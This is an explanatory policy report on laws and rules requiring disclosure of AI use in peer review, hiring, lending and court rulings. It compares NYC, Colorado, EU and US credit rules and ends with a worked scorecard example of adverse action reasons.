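# Disclosure rules for AI use in peer review, hiring, credit and courts, and whether they work

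## What disclosure rules are meant to do

Disclosure rules for artificial intelligence (AI) are laws, court orders and policies that require people to state that they used AI, or to explain a decision they made with its help. They apply to gatekeepers, the people and bodies that decide whether someone gets a publication, a job, a loan or a court ruling. In some fields they also apply to people who submit work to a gatekeeper, such as authors and lawyers. Some of these rules are meant to improve decisions. Others mainly establish who is responsible for a wrong decision, which they can do without making decisions any better.

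### Four settings

In peer review, researchers judge one another's papers before a journal or conference accepts them. In early 2025 an academic received a review with output from ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, left in the text. Ctrl. Alt. Tim's *Here is a revised version of your review with improved clarity* (2025) describes the incident and seems to take its title from the leftover line. The author concluded that a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system that produces text, had written the review. If so, the reviewer had presumably also pasted the unpublished manuscript into the chatbot. But the line would also fit a reviewer who drafted some comments and asked ChatGPT to tidy them, and only the reviewer could say for certain which happened. The author complained that researchers submit manuscripts to hear from their peers, and that anyone who wants ChatGPT's opinion can ask for it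 directly.

In January 2026, two California job seekers, Kistler and Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, which makes software that employers use to rank résumés. They allege in *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* that the company gathers data about applicants from sources such as LinkedIn, scores each person from 0 to 5 by "likelihood of success" and sells the results to employers, who often discard low scorers before anyone reads their applications. Applicants may not know that Eightfold exists. The company replied in April that it makes software for employers' internal use and that the federal law on consumer reports does not cover it (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). The suit was still pending in September, according to *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) by the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

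The lending case involves Earnest Operations, a student loan company. According to ABA Banking Journal's *AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025), Earnest had used AI-based models since 2014 to decide on personal and student loans in three stages, with "knockout rules" that rejected some applicants early. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), alleged that the company had failed to reduce the risk of unequal harm to non-white and non-citizen applicants. Earnest settled in July 2025.

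That same month, a federal court in Mississippi published an order full of errors. A law clerk to Judge Henry Wingate had drafted it with Perplexity, an AI tool that answers questions from material it finds online. The defendants asked for a correction, the court replaced the order three days later, and another order on August 1 described the mistakes as "clerical". According to The Spokesman-Review, neither Wingate nor Julien Neals, a New Jersey judge with a similar problem, admitted at first that AI had caused the errors. They explained the errors in October, after Senator Charles Grassley had written to both. Wingate (2025) replied that the document was an early draft that should not have been docketed. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, the two judges' orders between them misquoted state law, mentioned people who were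 not involved in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants.

These cases differ in how much the affected person could see. The Mississippi defendants could read the whole order and check it line by line, and the academic had the full review. A job seeker whom software ranks near the bottom may get only a rejection, or no reply at all.

### Who tells whom, and when

In all four cases the gatekeeper used the AI, so the gatekeeper would disclose that use to the person judged. Disclosure can also go the other way, as when an author tells a journal that an LLM helped write a paper, or a lawyer tells a judge the same about a brief. An author who admits to using AI tells someone with power over the outcome, whereas an employer who admits it risks little from any one applicant. Grassley saw a double standard here. In a speech that the Senate Judiciary Committee published as *Grassley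 Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, he complained that some judges think accountability "runs only one way".

This report covers disclosure by authors and lawyers mainly because researchers can measure it better than disclosure by employers and lenders. A journal holds both the paper and the author's declaration, and anyone with access can compare the two, but outsiders cannot see an employer's software. The report therefore has to use findings about authors in place of missing findings about employers and lenders. They are an imperfect substitute because authors have different motives for not disclosing AI use.

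Disclosure rules use three instruments. The first is prior notice, in which the gatekeeper tells people before a decision that it will use an automated tool in making it. New York City's hiring law requires this. The second is giving reasons after a refusal. A US lender that refuses credit or worsens its terms must send an adverse action notice giving the principal reasons, meaning the few factors that counted most against the applicant. The third is attestation, a signed or ticked statement in which a person declares AI use, denies it, or promises to avoid it. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) built its 2026 reviewing rules around such statements. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) describes two policies. One bans reviewers from using LLMs, and the other lets them use LLMs to understand a paper and polish their prose,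 but not to judge the work. Each reviewer declares which policy they will follow.

Each instrument provides different information. An applicant can learn from a prior notice that software will rank the résumés, but not why a particular résumé came last. A refusal letter can list income and debts without mentioning the model that weighed them. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that asking only whether to disclose is therefore unhelpful, and that it is better to ask what to disclose, to whom and when.

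Their list of the benefits of disclosure and the reasoning behind New York's law together suggest four ways disclosing AI use could help. The person judged can avoid the tool or contest its result. Outsiders can check the tool. The gatekeeper may behave better because it has to disclose. And a court, a regulator or an injured party can hold someone responsible afterwards. A rule may succeed in one of these ways and fail in the other three, so anyone citing evidence that "disclosure works" has to specify which one they mean.

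### Avoiding or contesting the tool

People can avoid an AI tool only if they are told about it before it is used. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the New York law, notice helps only if people can find it, understand it well enough to reason about the consequences, and act on it without the design of the process steering them elsewhere. They also need an alternative, but New York employers don't have to offer every applicant an assessment by a human, so avoiding the software may mean not applying for the job. Even applicants who have a choice have little basis for choosing, because no law requires employers to publish how biased their human recruiters are.

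The ICML scheme gives authors a better option. They can require reviewers who have agreed not to use LLMs and still get a review, provided they are willing to review without LLMs themselves. But the option works only if reviewers keep their promises, and the organisers concede that parts of their policy are "not realistically enforceable".

People can contest a decision only if they know what went wrong. Kistler and Bhaumik, who are suing Eightfold over its software's scores of applicants, quote a Senate report from 1969, when Congress was preparing its law on consumer reports. It warned that a person who does not know that a consumer report caused the rejection has no chance to "tell his side of the story". Their suit applies the same reasoning to software scores. Fortune (2026) compares their claim to the duty of credit rating agencies to explain a lowered score. The claim does not depend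 on showing that Eightfold's scores are biased, only that applicants could not see and correct them.

People also need a way to act on what a disclosure tells them. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that a challenge is meaningful only if the reviewers are impartial, have a right to the record, and can hear the case without the AI provider's permission, and if their findings can visibly lead to a remedy. Courts already come close to this. The Mississippi defendants got their order replaced in three days, months before Wingate explained the clerk's use of Perplexity, because the mistakes were visible in the order and a procedure existed for raising them. Disclosure of AI use would have added little to that correction. It could matter much more to a job seeker with a low score, provided that it came with the score and the data behind it, and before the employer had filled the post.

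Gatekeepers often object that applicants would use such information to game the system. Cofone and Strandburg agree that gaming is a real danger, but they limit the term to strategic behaviour that wins people outcomes they do not deserve. Under that definition, a borrower who learns which debts count against a loan application and pays them off is not gaming the system. They also point out that a gatekeeper with a poor tool has self-interested reasons to raise the objection.

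### Letting outsiders check

The Earnest allegations show why individual challenges are not enough. If a model turns down one group of applicants too often, someone has to examine many decisions together to detect it, because each refusal letter may be accurate about the person who receives it. Cofone and Strandburg propose that gatekeepers start by disclosing error rates, along with how outcomes vary across social groups. They think a gatekeeper can do this without exposing trade secrets or helping anyone game the tool. A gatekeeper whose figures showed large disparities would then have to explain them or disclose more.

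This works only if the rule requires the right information. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) finds that rules on AI training data often don't. California, for example, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets, including whether the data includes personal information. But someone who wants to know whether a particular document is in a dataset needs a way to query it. Similarly, a notice that software ranks job applicants would be accurate but wouldn't let anyone calculate how different groups fare.

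The information also has to be accurate, and outsiders need a way to find out when it is not. Shen and colleagues note that no one can tell by querying a finished model whether people consented to the use of their data, and that workers or suppliers who know a statement about consent is false may have to prompt a check. Outsiders probably have the same difficulty checking a lender or an employer, although the study does not cover either.

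More basically, outsiders must know whom the rule covers. New York lets employers judge whether their own software falls under the law, so a missing notice may mean that an employer broke the rule or that the rule never applied, and the public cannot tell which. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this ambiguity. Finally, someone must be able and willing to act on the results of the checks. Cofone and Strandburg assume that disclosure to the public or to an oversight body leads to accountability, and admit that achieving this is a complex problem of its own.

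### Making the gatekeeper more careful

A statement might improve a decision even if no applicant reads it. An employer that has to describe its software must first find out what the software does, and may discover problems. Cofone and Strandburg treat gatekeepers as agents of the public who may cut corners for their own benefit and use secrecy to hide it. On that view, a duty to explain gives gatekeepers a reason to test and fix their systems in advance. The New York law rests on a similar theory that publicity, the risk of federal action against discrimination and the choices of applicants should together push employers towards fairer tools.

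This works only if disclosing costs less than staying silent, and often it does not. An employer that publishes an unfavourable audit may give evidence to people who want to sue for discrimination, and *Null Compliance* observes that such a suit can cost far more than the fine for publishing nothing. The gatekeeper must also be able to change the tool. Most employers lease theirs from a vendor, so they can mainly just switch vendors or stop using it. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such software for New York jobs but kept it elsewhere. The employer did change its behaviour, but whether the replacement chose people more fairly is unknown.

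It is similarly unclear what prompted the judges' new measures. Wingate now has a second law clerk review every draft and wants a printed copy of each cited case attached, while Neals has forbidden clerks and interns to draft with AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee presents these measures as a response to Grassley's questions. But Wingate wrote that the new checks in his Mississippi chambers came "immediately", which would mean they were a response to the embarrassment of a faulty order, not to any demand for disclosure.

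### Holding someone responsible

Attestation fits this purpose best. It makes a named person responsible for a claim, so a false statement is an offence in itself, without proof that the AI did any harm. This only helps if someone can show that the statement is false. The ICML organisers plan to use detection software, but they do not treat a flag as proof, because the software makes mistakes and one of their two policies permits some LLM use. They say that invented content in a review is a clear violation.

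People are often responsible for their work even without a statement about AI. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) explains that a lawyer who signs a court filing already affirms that existing law or a non-frivolous argument supports it, whoever or whatever wrote the text. ICML reviewers are responsible for the full content of their reviews under both policies. In such settings, an extra declaration about AI doesn't create the duty, but it may warn people or make a later case easier to prove.

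It also matters whether the person blamed could have prevented the error. One judge pointed to a law clerk and the other to a student intern, and Grassley answered that a lawyer cannot excuse a bad brief by blaming a paralegal. In hiring, responsibility may also lie with a software company. Eightfold says that employers use its software for their own purposes, while the plaintiffs say that Eightfold itself compiles the reports. A notice that named only the employer would leave an applicant unaware of the company that produced the score. Attestation can even shift responsibility down to the person who signs. A conference that has collected a reviewer's promise can blame the reviewer when a chatbot turns out to have written the review, although the conference chose the reviewer and may have had no way of checking.

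## Telling applicants before a decision

How much a prior notice helps an applicant depends on what the law counts as using AI, what the employer must disclose and how early, what the applicant may request in return, and what the employer risks by not disclosing. Hiring laws differ on all of these points. New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial decision software, according to *Null Compliance*, and its law also requires notices to candidates.

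### New York City's Local Law 144

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers automated employment decision tools. These are software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates and substantially assists or replaces human discretion. An employer that uses such a tool for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and began enforcing them on July 5, 2023.

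The audit compares how often the tool favours different groups. The auditor takes each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who move forward, and divides it by the rate of the most successful group to get an impact ratio. In an example from the rules, 52% of white applicants and 44% of Black applicants move forward, so the ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them, but the law doesn't require any test for age or disability.

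Local Law 144 doesn't require an employer to act on a bad result. In another of the city's examples, a tool that scores "culture fit" puts 75% of Hispanic men above the median but only 25% of Asian women, a ratio of 0.33. The employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool, though laws against discrimination would still apply.

Readers may also learn little about a particular employer from the figures. Employers that use the same tool can share one audit based on their pooled data, even if they hire for different kinds of jobs. An employer can rely on a shared audit only if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Auditors must not guess the race or sex of applicants who did not state it. They leave those applicants out of the calculation, and the summary must include the number left out.

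The employer must post the summary in the employment section of its website, or link to it from there, and keep it up for at least six months after last using the tool. The city has no central register of audits, as *Null Compliance* points out, so anyone who wants to compare employers has to search their websites one at a time.

The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use a tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. Candidates can find out what type of data the tool collects, where the data comes from and how long the employer keeps it. If they ask in writing, the employer has 30 days to answer. These disclosures do not include the candidate's own score or how much it counted.

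The employer must give the notice at least ten business days before using the tool. It can write to each candidate, put the notice in the job posting, or put a general notice on its careers page that names no position. Once a general notice has been up for ten business days, the employer can use the tool on every later vacancy without waiting again. Most applicants to an employer that uses this option will therefore first see the job after the waiting period has ended, and they may be scored the day they apply, without time to prepare or look for another job.

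The statute requires the notice to let candidates request "an alternative selection process or accommodation", but DCWP's rules let the employer refuse unless another law, such as one on disability, entitles the candidate to an accommodation.

An employer faces a civil penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and for each other violation on the same day. Each later violation costs between $500 and $1,500. Each day an employer uses a tool in breach of the audit and posting rules is a separate violation, and so is each failure to give a candidate a required notice. An employer that used one unaudited tool every day for a year could therefore owe around $546,000 for that alone. However, *Null Compliance* describes enforcement as dependent on complaints, and job seekers cannot sue under the law. DCWP asks people who complain to include the name and type of the tool, which a candidate who never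 received a notice is unlikely to know. New York's State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

### Why the same software can bring different duties

Many employers use software that scores applicants without falling under Local Law 144, because the law depends on how much the score counts. DCWP's rules treat a tool as substantially assisting or replacing human discretion if the employer does any one of the following:

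- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other single criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion that it reached on other grounds, including a person's judgement.

Suppose two employers lease the same résumé scorer. The first gives the score 40% of the weight in choosing whom to interview, and experience and a writing test 30% each. It must commission an audit, publish the results and notify candidates. The second weights the three criteria equally and has none of these duties, because the score counts no more than either of the other criteria. Someone who applied to both would be scored by the same software but might hear about it from only one of them. *Null Compliance* also notes that the legal status of identical models depends on how each employer organises its hiring.

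The test is also hard for employers to apply. Many hiring decisions involve no explicit weights, and a recruiter who glances at a score before reading a résumé may not know how much the score affected the decision. Employers also make this judgement themselves, and they have an incentive to decide that the score counted no more than other factors.

DCWP's September 2022 draft of the rules would have covered more of these cases, because it applied to any employer that used a tool's output to "overrule or modify" other conclusions. DCWP dropped "or modify" from the final version. If a low score leads a recruiter to move a candidate from the interview list to the reserve list, the score has modified the recruiter's judgement, but it is debatable whether it has overruled it. DCWP said it changed the definition to make it more focused.

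The law also covers a tool only if a computer at least partly determines which inputs matter and how much. A points system whose weights a manager set by hand seems to fall outside it, even if software adds up the points. Programs that only transcribe interviews are exempt. So is software that searches a bank of résumés for people to invite to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job. Such software can exclude people without their knowing that there was a vacancy.

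New York City's rules apply only to jobs linked to an office in the city, including fully remote jobs that the employer assigns to one. Only city residents have a right to notice, so an employer filling a job in Manhattan doesn't have to notify an applicant who lives in New Jersey, although it must still have the tool audited.

The city doesn't appear to have changed these rules in 2026. The agency's page, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, mentioned no amendment as of August. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) borrows the definition of an automated employment decision tool but only orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, including how the city hires them. The pending bills and proposed rules in WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November survey of DCWP's plans, don't include a revision of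 Local Law 144 either. Enforcement may change, though. WilmerHale expects the agency to become more aggressive under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. Levine has stressed enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

### Colorado's rewritten law

Colorado's new law, the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies in more situations and gives people more they can use after a refusal. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14, 2026, and it takes effect for decisions made from January 1, 2027. It covers hiring, lending, housing, insurance, education, health care and essential public services.

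A company has duties under the act when software "materially influences" a decision. The software's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending people, but it doesn't have to outweigh other factors. Both employers with the résumé scorer would therefore need to give notice in Colorado, whether the score counted for 40% or a third.

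The act exempts clerical uses and software that organises or summarises information for a human reviewer without producing a score, ranking or other inference that materially influences the decision. The second exemption may be hard to apply to LLMs. If a chatbot condenses a ten-page application into five sentences and leaves out the candidate's best project, the summary could hurt the candidate's chances as much as a low score would, but it is less clear whether it contains an "inference" about the candidate.

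Colorado's act requires the company to tell people that it used or will use the software in a decision affecting them, and how to get more information. A prominent public notice is enough if people can reach it where they deal with the company, for example through a link beside an application form. The act sets no minimum waiting period. The notice also doesn't have to list the qualifications that the software assesses, so a Colorado applicant may learn less before the decision than a New York applicant.

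Most of the difference is in what the company must do after a decision. Within 30 days of turning someone down, it must describe the decision and the software's role in it in plain language. It must also explain the person's rights and give them a simple way to request further details, including the software's name, its developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. These details would help with one problem in the Eightfold suit, which is that applicants may never have heard of the company that scored them. The company can withhold trade secrets, but must tell the applicant that it is doing so.

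A rejected applicant can then have factual errors in the data corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores. Someone whose record shows the wrong dates of employment can have the dates fixed, but can't demand a higher score by arguing that the software underrated their experience. For that they need human review. The act requires a reviewer who has the authority and training to change the decision, looks at the underlying evidence, and doesn't simply default to the software's output.

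However, companies have to offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". An employer that rejected 5,000 applicants for one job could argue, perhaps correctly, that reviewing them all would cost too much. The right to human review could therefore be weakest where employers rely most on software.

Colorado's act doesn't require bias audits or published selection rates, so a researcher looking for unequal treatment of groups will learn more under New York's law, at least from employers that comply. A rejected applicant will usually learn more under Colorado's.

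Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties. Before acting on a violation that can still be fixed, the attorney general must give the company notice and 60 days to fix it, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The act creates no new right for individuals to sue. The legislature gave the state's Department of Law $46,190 for the act's first budget year, assuming the work would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. That seems very little for a law covering so many kinds of decisions.

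The attorney general must adopt rules on explanations, correction and human review by January 1, 2027, the day companies' duties begin. If the rules come at the deadline, companies will have no time to adapt. The attorney general may also define "materially influence" more precisely, with examples and presumptions, but the act sets no deadline for that.

### What happened to Colorado's 2024 act

The new act replaces a much more demanding one. The 2024 act required users of AI systems to take steps to prevent discrimination by algorithms (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The law firm Lathrop GPM notes that businesses had criticised the act's broad duties to manage risk and carry out impact assessments, which are written analyses of the harm a system might do. The new duties mostly concern what a company tells people about its software, rather than how well the company controls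 it.

Nobody has enforced the 2024 duties. They were due to start on June 30, 2026, but xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, challenged the act, and on April 27 a federal court blocked enforcement while the litigation continued. The replacement act does not repeal the old duties until January 2027, six months after they were due to begin. Attorney General Phillip Weiser dealt with this gap by confirming that he would not enforce the original law over the summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

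xAI's suit may also affect the new act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) described the suit as still pending in May and warned that it could delay the January start.

### Illinois, California, Ontario and the EU

Other governments set different thresholds for requiring notice. Illinois's House Bill 3773, in force since January 1, 2026, amends the state's Human Rights Act. It requires notice when an employer uses AI for recruitment, hiring, promotion or certain other employment decisions, regardless of how much the AI influenced the decision. The text refers to notice to "an employee", although the listed uses include recruitment and hiring. It leaves the timing and form of the notice to the state's Department of Human Rights.

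Ontario's rule started on the same day and is similarly broad. An employer with at least 25 employees that uses AI to screen, assess or select applicants must say so in any public job posting. Applicants therefore see this notice before they apply, which New York's law does not guarantee.

California's privacy regulations apply more narrowly. From January 1, 2027, businesses must give notice before using technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions such as hiring. The rule does not cover an employer if a person who understands the output analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

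The European Union's AI Act classes software for filtering applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that it is doing so. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for this duty. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to December 2027 at the latest. Unless the EU adopted that delay, the duty already applies.

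| Jurisdiction | Use that triggers notice | When applicants learn of it | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Output is the sole or heaviest factor, or overrules another conclusion | Ten business days before use, but a standing web notice is enough | July 5, 2023 (enforcement) |
| Colorado | Output is more than trivial and affects the outcome | Before use, with an explanation within 30 days of a refusal | January 1, 2027 |
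| Illinois | AI used for listed employment decisions | Left to the state's regulator | January 1, 2026 |
| California | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Before use | January 1, 2027 |
| Ontario | AI screens, assesses or selects applicants | In the job posting | January 1, 2026 |
| European Union | High-risk system makes a decision or assists in it | No fixed lead time | August 2, 2026, with a proposed delay to December 2027 |

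A broad trigger for disclosure leaves employers less room to argue that a rule doesn't apply to them. But if most large employers use some AI in hiring, most of their postings will carry much the same sentence, and applicants will not be able to tell a program that sorts applications by date from one that rejects half of them. A narrow trigger singles out the uses that matter more, but it also gives employers a reason to have a person review the software's output so that they can avoid disclosure. That review could improve decisions if the person examines the applications, but it adds very little if the person approves whatever the software suggests, and an outsider would struggle to tell which is happening.

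### A recruiter who usually follows the ranking

Suppose an employer receives 300 applications for one job. Software ranks them by predicted fit, and a recruiter invites 20 people to interview. The recruiter can open any résumé and sometimes picks someone from lower down, but usually follows the ranking.

Suppose software ranks 300 applicants for a job in Manhattan, and a recruiter uses the ranking to choose whom to interview. The employer probably has to give notice. New York City's Local Law 144 covers this kind of ranking, and choosing whom to interview counts as an employment decision even though the final choice comes later. Whether notice is due then depends on how much the ranking counted. If the recruiter opens only the top 40 résumés, the ranking alone has eliminated the other 260 applicants, and the employer must notify candidates who live in the city. If the recruiter reads all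 300, the answer is less certain. Usually following the ranking suggests that it carries the most weight, but the recruiter and the software might favour the same people for the same reasons. The best evidence would come from cases in which the recruiter first preferred someone else. If the ranking normally prevailed in those cases, it overruled the recruiter's judgement, and notice would be due. Few outsiders could see that evidence, and the employer could call the ranking one factor among several and send no notice.

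In Denver, the employer would almost certainly have to give applicants notice for a decision made after January 1, 2027, even if the recruiter read every résumé. The act lists ranking people as an example of affecting an outcome, and a recruiter who usually follows a ranking is giving it more than trivial weight. The employer would also have to explain to each rejected applicant, within 30 days, what the ranking did.

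An employer in Paris would have to notify candidates once the EU's duties for high-risk systems apply, even if the software only assists in the decision. The AI Act exempts some systems that don't materially influence decisions, but not those that profile people, and predicting how well someone fits a job from their résumé is profiling. The employer would therefore have to inform candidates even if the recruiter disregarded the software's ranking half the time.

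## Giving reasons after a refusal

Hiring laws mostly require disclosure before the decision. US lending law requires it afterwards, in an adverse action notice, under a duty Congress added to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1976. The notice must give the principal reasons for the refusal, but it need not mention AI.

### What a US lender must send

ECOA bans discrimination in lending on grounds such as race, sex, religion and age. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires lenders to give notice when they refuse an application, close an account, worsen its terms or decline to raise a credit limit (12 CFR 1002.9). It doesn't require notice when a lender worsens the terms for all or nearly all accounts of the same class at once.

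The lender has 30 days to notify the applicant, starting when it has all the information it normally considers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal agency for consumer lending, publishes an official commentary on these rules. According to its *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender can refuse an application as incomplete only if it lacks the data to decide. If it has enough data and refuses for another reason, it must give that reason.

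The letter can either state the reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. In the second case, the applicant has 60 days to ask and the lender then has 30 days to answer, so the reasons can arrive four months after the application.

A lender must give specific reasons, naming factors it actually considered or scored. It can't just write that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score or that the refusal followed from internal standards. Nor can it leave out a principal reason just because the applicant might find it odd. The commentary's example is "age of automobile", which few people would connect with repaying a loan. The CFPB sets no maximum number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

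A letter can meet all these requirements and still be fairly uninformative. Regulation B does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant, so the lender can write "length of residence" without adding "too short". The lender also does not have to state the passing score, the weight of each factor or how far the applicant fell short.

Many lenders decide in stages, as the student lender Earnest did with its knockout rules. If a single fact such as a bankruptcy triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If the score falls in a band between approval and refusal and an officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both stages. An applicant might be able to guess from the reasons which stage went badly,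 but the lender need not say in the letter whether a person or a model was responsible for that stage. Colorado's new act will require banks to disclose their use of AI, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026).

### The credit report notice

A refused applicant often also receives a list of the key factors that lowered their credit score, which is easy to confuse with the principal reasons for the refusal. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires a lender that relied even partly on a consumer report to say so. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four key factors, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries.

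The key factors explain the credit score, which another company usually calculates, while the principal reasons explain the lender's decision. Suppose missed card payments have lowered someone's credit score. The lender gives the score some weight but refuses the loan mainly because the applicant started a new job last month. Missed payments would be a key factor, and length of employment would be a principal reason. Under the commentary, a lender can't send the key factors in place of the principal reasons.

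FCRA also covers employers, landlords and insurers that act on consumer reports, whereas ECOA's notice rules bind only creditors. The job seekers suing Eightfold therefore rely on FCRA. If Eightfold's scores are consumer reports, the employers that buy them have duties to applicants too.

An applicant's rights can also depend on where the data came from. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of a lender that refuses credit after checking an applicant's rental history. If the lender bought the record from a company that compiles consumer reports, the lender must name that company, and the applicant can dispute errors with it. If the applicant uploaded bank statements showing the rent payments, there is no such company to contact. In both cases, the lender must give the applicant the principal reasons for the refusal.

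### The CFPB's circulars on AI

In 2020 the CFPB was fairly relaxed about AI in lending. *CFPB Says Creditors Must Provide Reasons For Taking Adverse Action* (2022), by the law firm Goodwin, reports that a post from the bureau's Office of Fair Lending described the existing rules as having "built-in flexibility" for AI. The bureau later added a disclaimer saying the post described the notice requirements incompletely.

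By then the bureau had taken a stricter position. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that ECOA does not permit a lender to use a model so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons for turning someone down. The lender cannot use its failure to understand its own model as a defence. In a footnote, the bureau also warned that methods for explaining a model's output after the fact only approximate what the model does. The lender must therefore be able to check the approximation, which may not be possible with some models.

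Regulation B comes with sample forms that list common reasons for refusing credit, and a lender may tick whichever is closest. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB said that this breaks the law if the closest reason isn't the real one. If a model lowered an applicant's score because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be good enough, even if the lender used profession to predict income. Likewise, a lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped would probably have to name the type of shop or goods, since "purchasing history" would be too vague.

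Some industry lawyers disliked this. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023) accused the bureau of "overt suspicion" towards AI. The circular's tone may justify that charge, since it also warns about consumer surveillance. But its central rule was not new or specific to AI, because under the commentary on the sample forms, ticking the closest reason was already not enough.

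The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, when it withdrew 67 documents at once (*Withdrawn Guidance*), and it has since replaced the web text of the 2023 circular with a note that it is archived. In *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the bureau explained that it wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. It also said that it had little need for guidance because it was cutting back enforcement, and that nobody's reliance on the old documents justified keeping them. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", but the CFPB's *Guidance*, an index last updated in June 2026, showed no supervisory guidance from 2026.

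Lenders still have to give reasons. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), a consumer advocacy group, pointed out that the withdrawal left the statutes, regulations and official interpretations unchanged, and that courts may still consider the bureau's earlier reasoning. The NCLC has an interest in saying so, but the text supports it, since the commentary still requires reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The withdrawal did remove the explicit warning against models that lenders can't explain, along with the examples about professions and shopping. A lender could now argue more easily that "insufficient projected income" is specific enough, though a court might well disagree.

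Enforcement has probably changed more than the law has. The CFPB said it would not prioritise action against companies that ignored the withdrawn guidance, which leaves more enforcement to state attorneys general, other federal regulators and private lawsuits. One of those regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, has its own AI guidance for banks. The advocacy group Better Markets complained in November that the guidance does not address the risk of algorithms refusing credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

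The CFPB has also amended Regulation B, effective July 21, 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of which concerns adverse action notices. One removes the "effects test", under which a lending practice could count as discriminatory because of its unequal results, whatever the lender intended. This arguably makes the notices more important, since Congress hoped that having to explain refusals would discourage lenders from discriminating. But as the Earnest allegations showed, individual letters can't reveal unequal treatment of groups.

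### Calculating reasons from a scorecard

Lenders have long used scorecards, which give an applicant points for each factor and add them up. An applicant whose total is below the pass mark has usually lost points on several factors, so the lender needs a way to decide which were the principal reasons for the refusal.

Under the CFPB's commentary, a lender can identify the principal reasons for a refusal in two ways. It can choose the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for people who reached or slightly exceeded the pass mark, or the factors on which they fell furthest below the average for all applicants.

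In this invented example, an applicant needs 150 points to pass. Credit utilisation is the share of available credit that a person is using, and recent inquiries are lenders' recent checks of that person's credit file. More points are better for every factor.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just pass | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit utilisation | 20 | 45 | 25 | 42 | 22 |
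| Length of history | 30 | 36 | 6 | 48 | 18 |
| Recent inquiries | 25 | 33 | 8 | 30 | 5 |
| Income | 35 | 38 | 3 | 37 | 2 |
| Total | 110 | 152 | 42 | 157 | 47 |

A lender that gives two reasons will list utilisation and inquiries if it compares the applicant with people who only just pass, but utilisation and length of history if it compares the applicant with the average of all applicants. The applicant, scorecard and refusal are the same in both cases, and the CFPB accepts both methods.

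The answers differ because people who just pass also tend to have short credit histories, with an average score of 36 compared with 48 for everyone. The applicant's score of 30 is 6 points below the first average and 18 below the second.

The choice could affect what the applicant does next. Someone who reads "recent inquiries" may stop applying for credit for a few months, while someone who reads "length of history" can do little except wait. Neither letter would show how much the applicant needs to improve. If they raised their scores for utilisation and inquiries to the average of those who just pass, their total would rise to 143, and the lender would refuse them again.

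The commentary also allows any other method that gives results "substantially similar" to those of either comparison. This leaves lenders considerable freedom, because the two comparisons can give different results, as the example shows.

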